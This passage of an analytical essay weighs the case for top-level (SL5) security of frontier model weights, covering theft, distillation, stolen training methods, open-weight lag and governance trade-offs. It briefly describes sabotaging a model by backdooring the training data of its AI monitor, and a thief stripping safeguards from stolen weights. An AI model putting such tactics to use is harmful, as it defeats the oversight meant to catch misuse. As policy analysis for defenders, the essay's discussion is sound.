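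The policy researcher Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that extreme security sometimes works. Governments have kept nuclear weapons from thieves for decades, and companies protect secret keys that would be worth billions of dollars if stolen. The comparison is imperfect because a key performs one narrow operation, while a model answers open-ended questions. His better argument is that weights are very large and hardly anyone needs direct access to them. He also doesn't want this level of security for every model, so a lab could isolate one site and leave the rest of the company as it is.

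Brundage acknowledges that Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's heavily protected Natanz nuclear site, reportedly for around $1 billion. They only had to get a small program in, whereas a weight thief has to get terabytes out. But a small input may be enough to do great harm. The Apollo researcher thinks a capable attacker could sabotage an advanced model much more easily than steal it, for example by planting a backdoor in the training data of the AI system that monitors the model. SL5 protects less against sabotage than against theft, because a lab can limit outgoing data much more tightly than incoming data.

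### Copying the answers

A rival can also get some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their AI strategy.

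It's much less clear how far distillation closes the gap. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would hardly have mattered. The best models also need reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace that.

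Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce a rival's computing needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Smaller distilled models are also less capable. On a hard science test, DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5%, while a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

The US agencies say Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 rivalled Fable on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But in British and American government tests of its hacking ability, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for top US models, as Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi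 K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Claude's safeguards may have left little hacking advice to copy, but a thief with the weights could try to remove those safeguards and get the full ability.

Labs can make distillation harder. The US agencies recommend looking for suspicious usage, sharing warnings between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. According to Interconnects, blocking distillation completely is almost impossible while a lab sells access to its best model. SL5 avoids this problem because a model on an SL5 network has no outside customers whose accounts a rival could imitate, but giving up those customers is a major loss for the lab.

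### Learning the methods

A rival that learns how a lab trains its models can build its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal training methods and define five levels of security for protecting them, parallel to RAND's levels for weights. Six of the 44 are additions to RAND's framework, including reading over someone's shoulder and drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation. The 20 experts they consulted thought even amateurs could exploit some of the 44, such as exposed passwords and former employees.

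The highest of these levels would change researchers' lives far more than SL5 for weights would. Nobody could do sensitive work remotely, travel would be restricted, and staff might have to live on site. No one could work in more than one of the most secret areas, although AI research often depends on combining ideas. The experts mostly agreed that such measures would be very costly but disagreed about whether the extra security was worth it. Brundage expects protecting most methods to be too expensive.

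A stolen method is less useful to a rival that lacks computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 27 months to match the leader's current model, even if it learned every new method immediately. If distillation cut the computing power needed to a third, the wait would be about a year shorter. Stolen weights would remove the wait because the leader has already trained the model. Stealing weights therefore helps a rival most when it has enough chips to run a frontier model but too few to train one.

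### Waiting for an open-weight model

Attackers may not need to steal a model if they can wait for a similar open-weight one, which anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the hacking abilities of open-weight and frontier models, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks several skills. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

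| Comparison | Typical gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, overall, since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, summer 2026 | 4–7 months | UK AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |

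Private benchmarks probably give the fairer comparison, because developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen. But even a model that trails by six months can be dangerous. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

Protecting weights therefore seems to delay the spread of most abilities by months rather than years. UK AISI treats those months as time for defenders to prepare. These figures compare released models, so they may understate the lead of a model that a lab uses internally for months before release or never releases.

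### What a lead of a few months is worth

An invented example shows how the value of protecting weights depends on the lead they give. Suppose a model is worth $1 billion a month to its lab until a rival has an equally good one. A thief needs one month to steal the weights and start using them. Better security reduces the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. In the last column, an outbound cap lengthens the theft to six months.

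| Lead without theft | Lead lost to a one-month theft | Value of the better security | Lead lost to a six-month theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | $0.6 billion | None |
| 7 months | 6 months | $1.2 billion | 1 month |
| 14 months | 13 months | $2.6 billion | 8 months |

If the lab trained one such model a year for five years, better security would be worth $3 billion with a four-month lead and $6 billion with a seven-month lead. Building a one-gigawatt site to SL5 would add $3.3 billion by the earlier estimate, so the added security would pay for itself with the seven-month lead but not quite with the four-month lead.

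Slower research could easily reverse that result. A 10% slowdown that rivals don't share would set the lab back five weeks in the first year, at a cost of roughly $1.2 billion. That would cancel the gain from a seven-month lead, even before counting the cost of the building. A lab with a short lead should therefore prefer measures that delay theft without slowing research much. In this example, a cap that makes theft take six months protects all of a four-month lead.

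The example assumes that every month of lead is worth the same, which may be badly wrong for a model that can do most AI research. Suppose such a model could train a much better successor in four months, and the successor could do the same in another four. A rival that stole the first model and had similar computing power could start the same process almost immediately. A seven-month lead would be worth nearly two generations of models. If each step required far more computing power than the rival had, the theft would matter less.

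### The price of secrecy

Tight security may slow AI safety research. The Apollo researcher notes that much of the most promising safety work involves testing the strongest available model in many ways, which requires giving many people wide access. Under strict security, researchers would also see fewer results from other teams and couldn't freely use the newest model as a research assistant.

Even so, the Apollo researcher calls this a minimal burden for a company building technology that could cause extreme harm. Much of the testing also requires only asking the model questions and reading its answers, which a narrow interface allows. Outside researchers can study the internals of open-weight models instead, and UK AISI says some of its own safety work depends on these models. Interpretability research on the strongest model would suffer most, so a lab should fund a safety team and suitable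 tools inside the enclave from the start.

Outsiders would also find it harder to check what a lab was doing. Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that good intentions can't replace a system of governance, and that progress and legitimacy depend on broad participation. SL5 could concentrate power further, because few companies can afford it and governments would probably have to help. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* favours a partnership between governments and companies, but accepts that government involvement carries its own risks.

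One reply is that theft wouldn't spread power the way Konwinski wants. A spy agency that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so the public would gain neither access nor influence. A lab can also publish safety results and some of its methods while protecting its weights. But securing the weights doesn't stop the lab's leaders, or a government, from misusing the model. A lab could reduce that danger by letting independent evaluators work inside its SL5 site and giving them records that its leaders can't alter. It could also require an outside party's approval for changes to the access rules. These conditions are easier to demand before a government pays for the site than afterwards.

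People also disagree about whether defenders need open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in July to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI replies that developers shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. SL5 doesn't require a ban on open models, but if labs keep their best models behind an air gap, hospitals and other defenders won't be able to use them either.

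Better security might also encourage a race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that winning becomes more valuable if the loser can't steal the winner's model, though it doesn't claim that this effect is likely or that it outweighs the benefits. Security could also discourage racing, because a lab with a secure lead can use some of that lead for safety tests, while a lab that fears its rival will soon have a copy of its model has little reason to slow down. Nobody seems to know which effect is stronger, and a secure lead makes the world safer only if the leading lab uses it to be more careful.

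### Which models would justify it?

Supporters of SL5 disagree about how much to protect. In 2024, Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* called for leading American labs to protect both their weights and their key methods, arguing that theft could hand superintelligence to the Chinese government. Others would require SL5 for weights once AI makes AI research about ten times faster, and for methods soon afterwards. They also want to stop attackers from secretly using the model on the lab's own computers. The tenfold threshold is ambiguous, because ten times as much research labour might speed up progress by much less than ten times if computing power is scarce.

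Brundage would reserve top security for the most capable models and those that use very sensitive data or perform very sensitive tasks. The practitioners who think SL5 is impossible give no threshold and would rather prepare for what happens after a theft. People who worry mainly about concentrated power have a reason to want SL5 for as few models as possible, with outside oversight of each one.

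The case for SL5 looks weak for a model that a lab sells to the public. Rivals can distil it, open-weight models may match it within a year, and the required isolation would end the sales. The case is much stronger for an unreleased model that can do most AI research, or one that is far better than any open model at helping to develop weapons. The lab gives up less revenue by isolating such a model, and a stolen copy would save the thief much more than a few months of ordinary progress.
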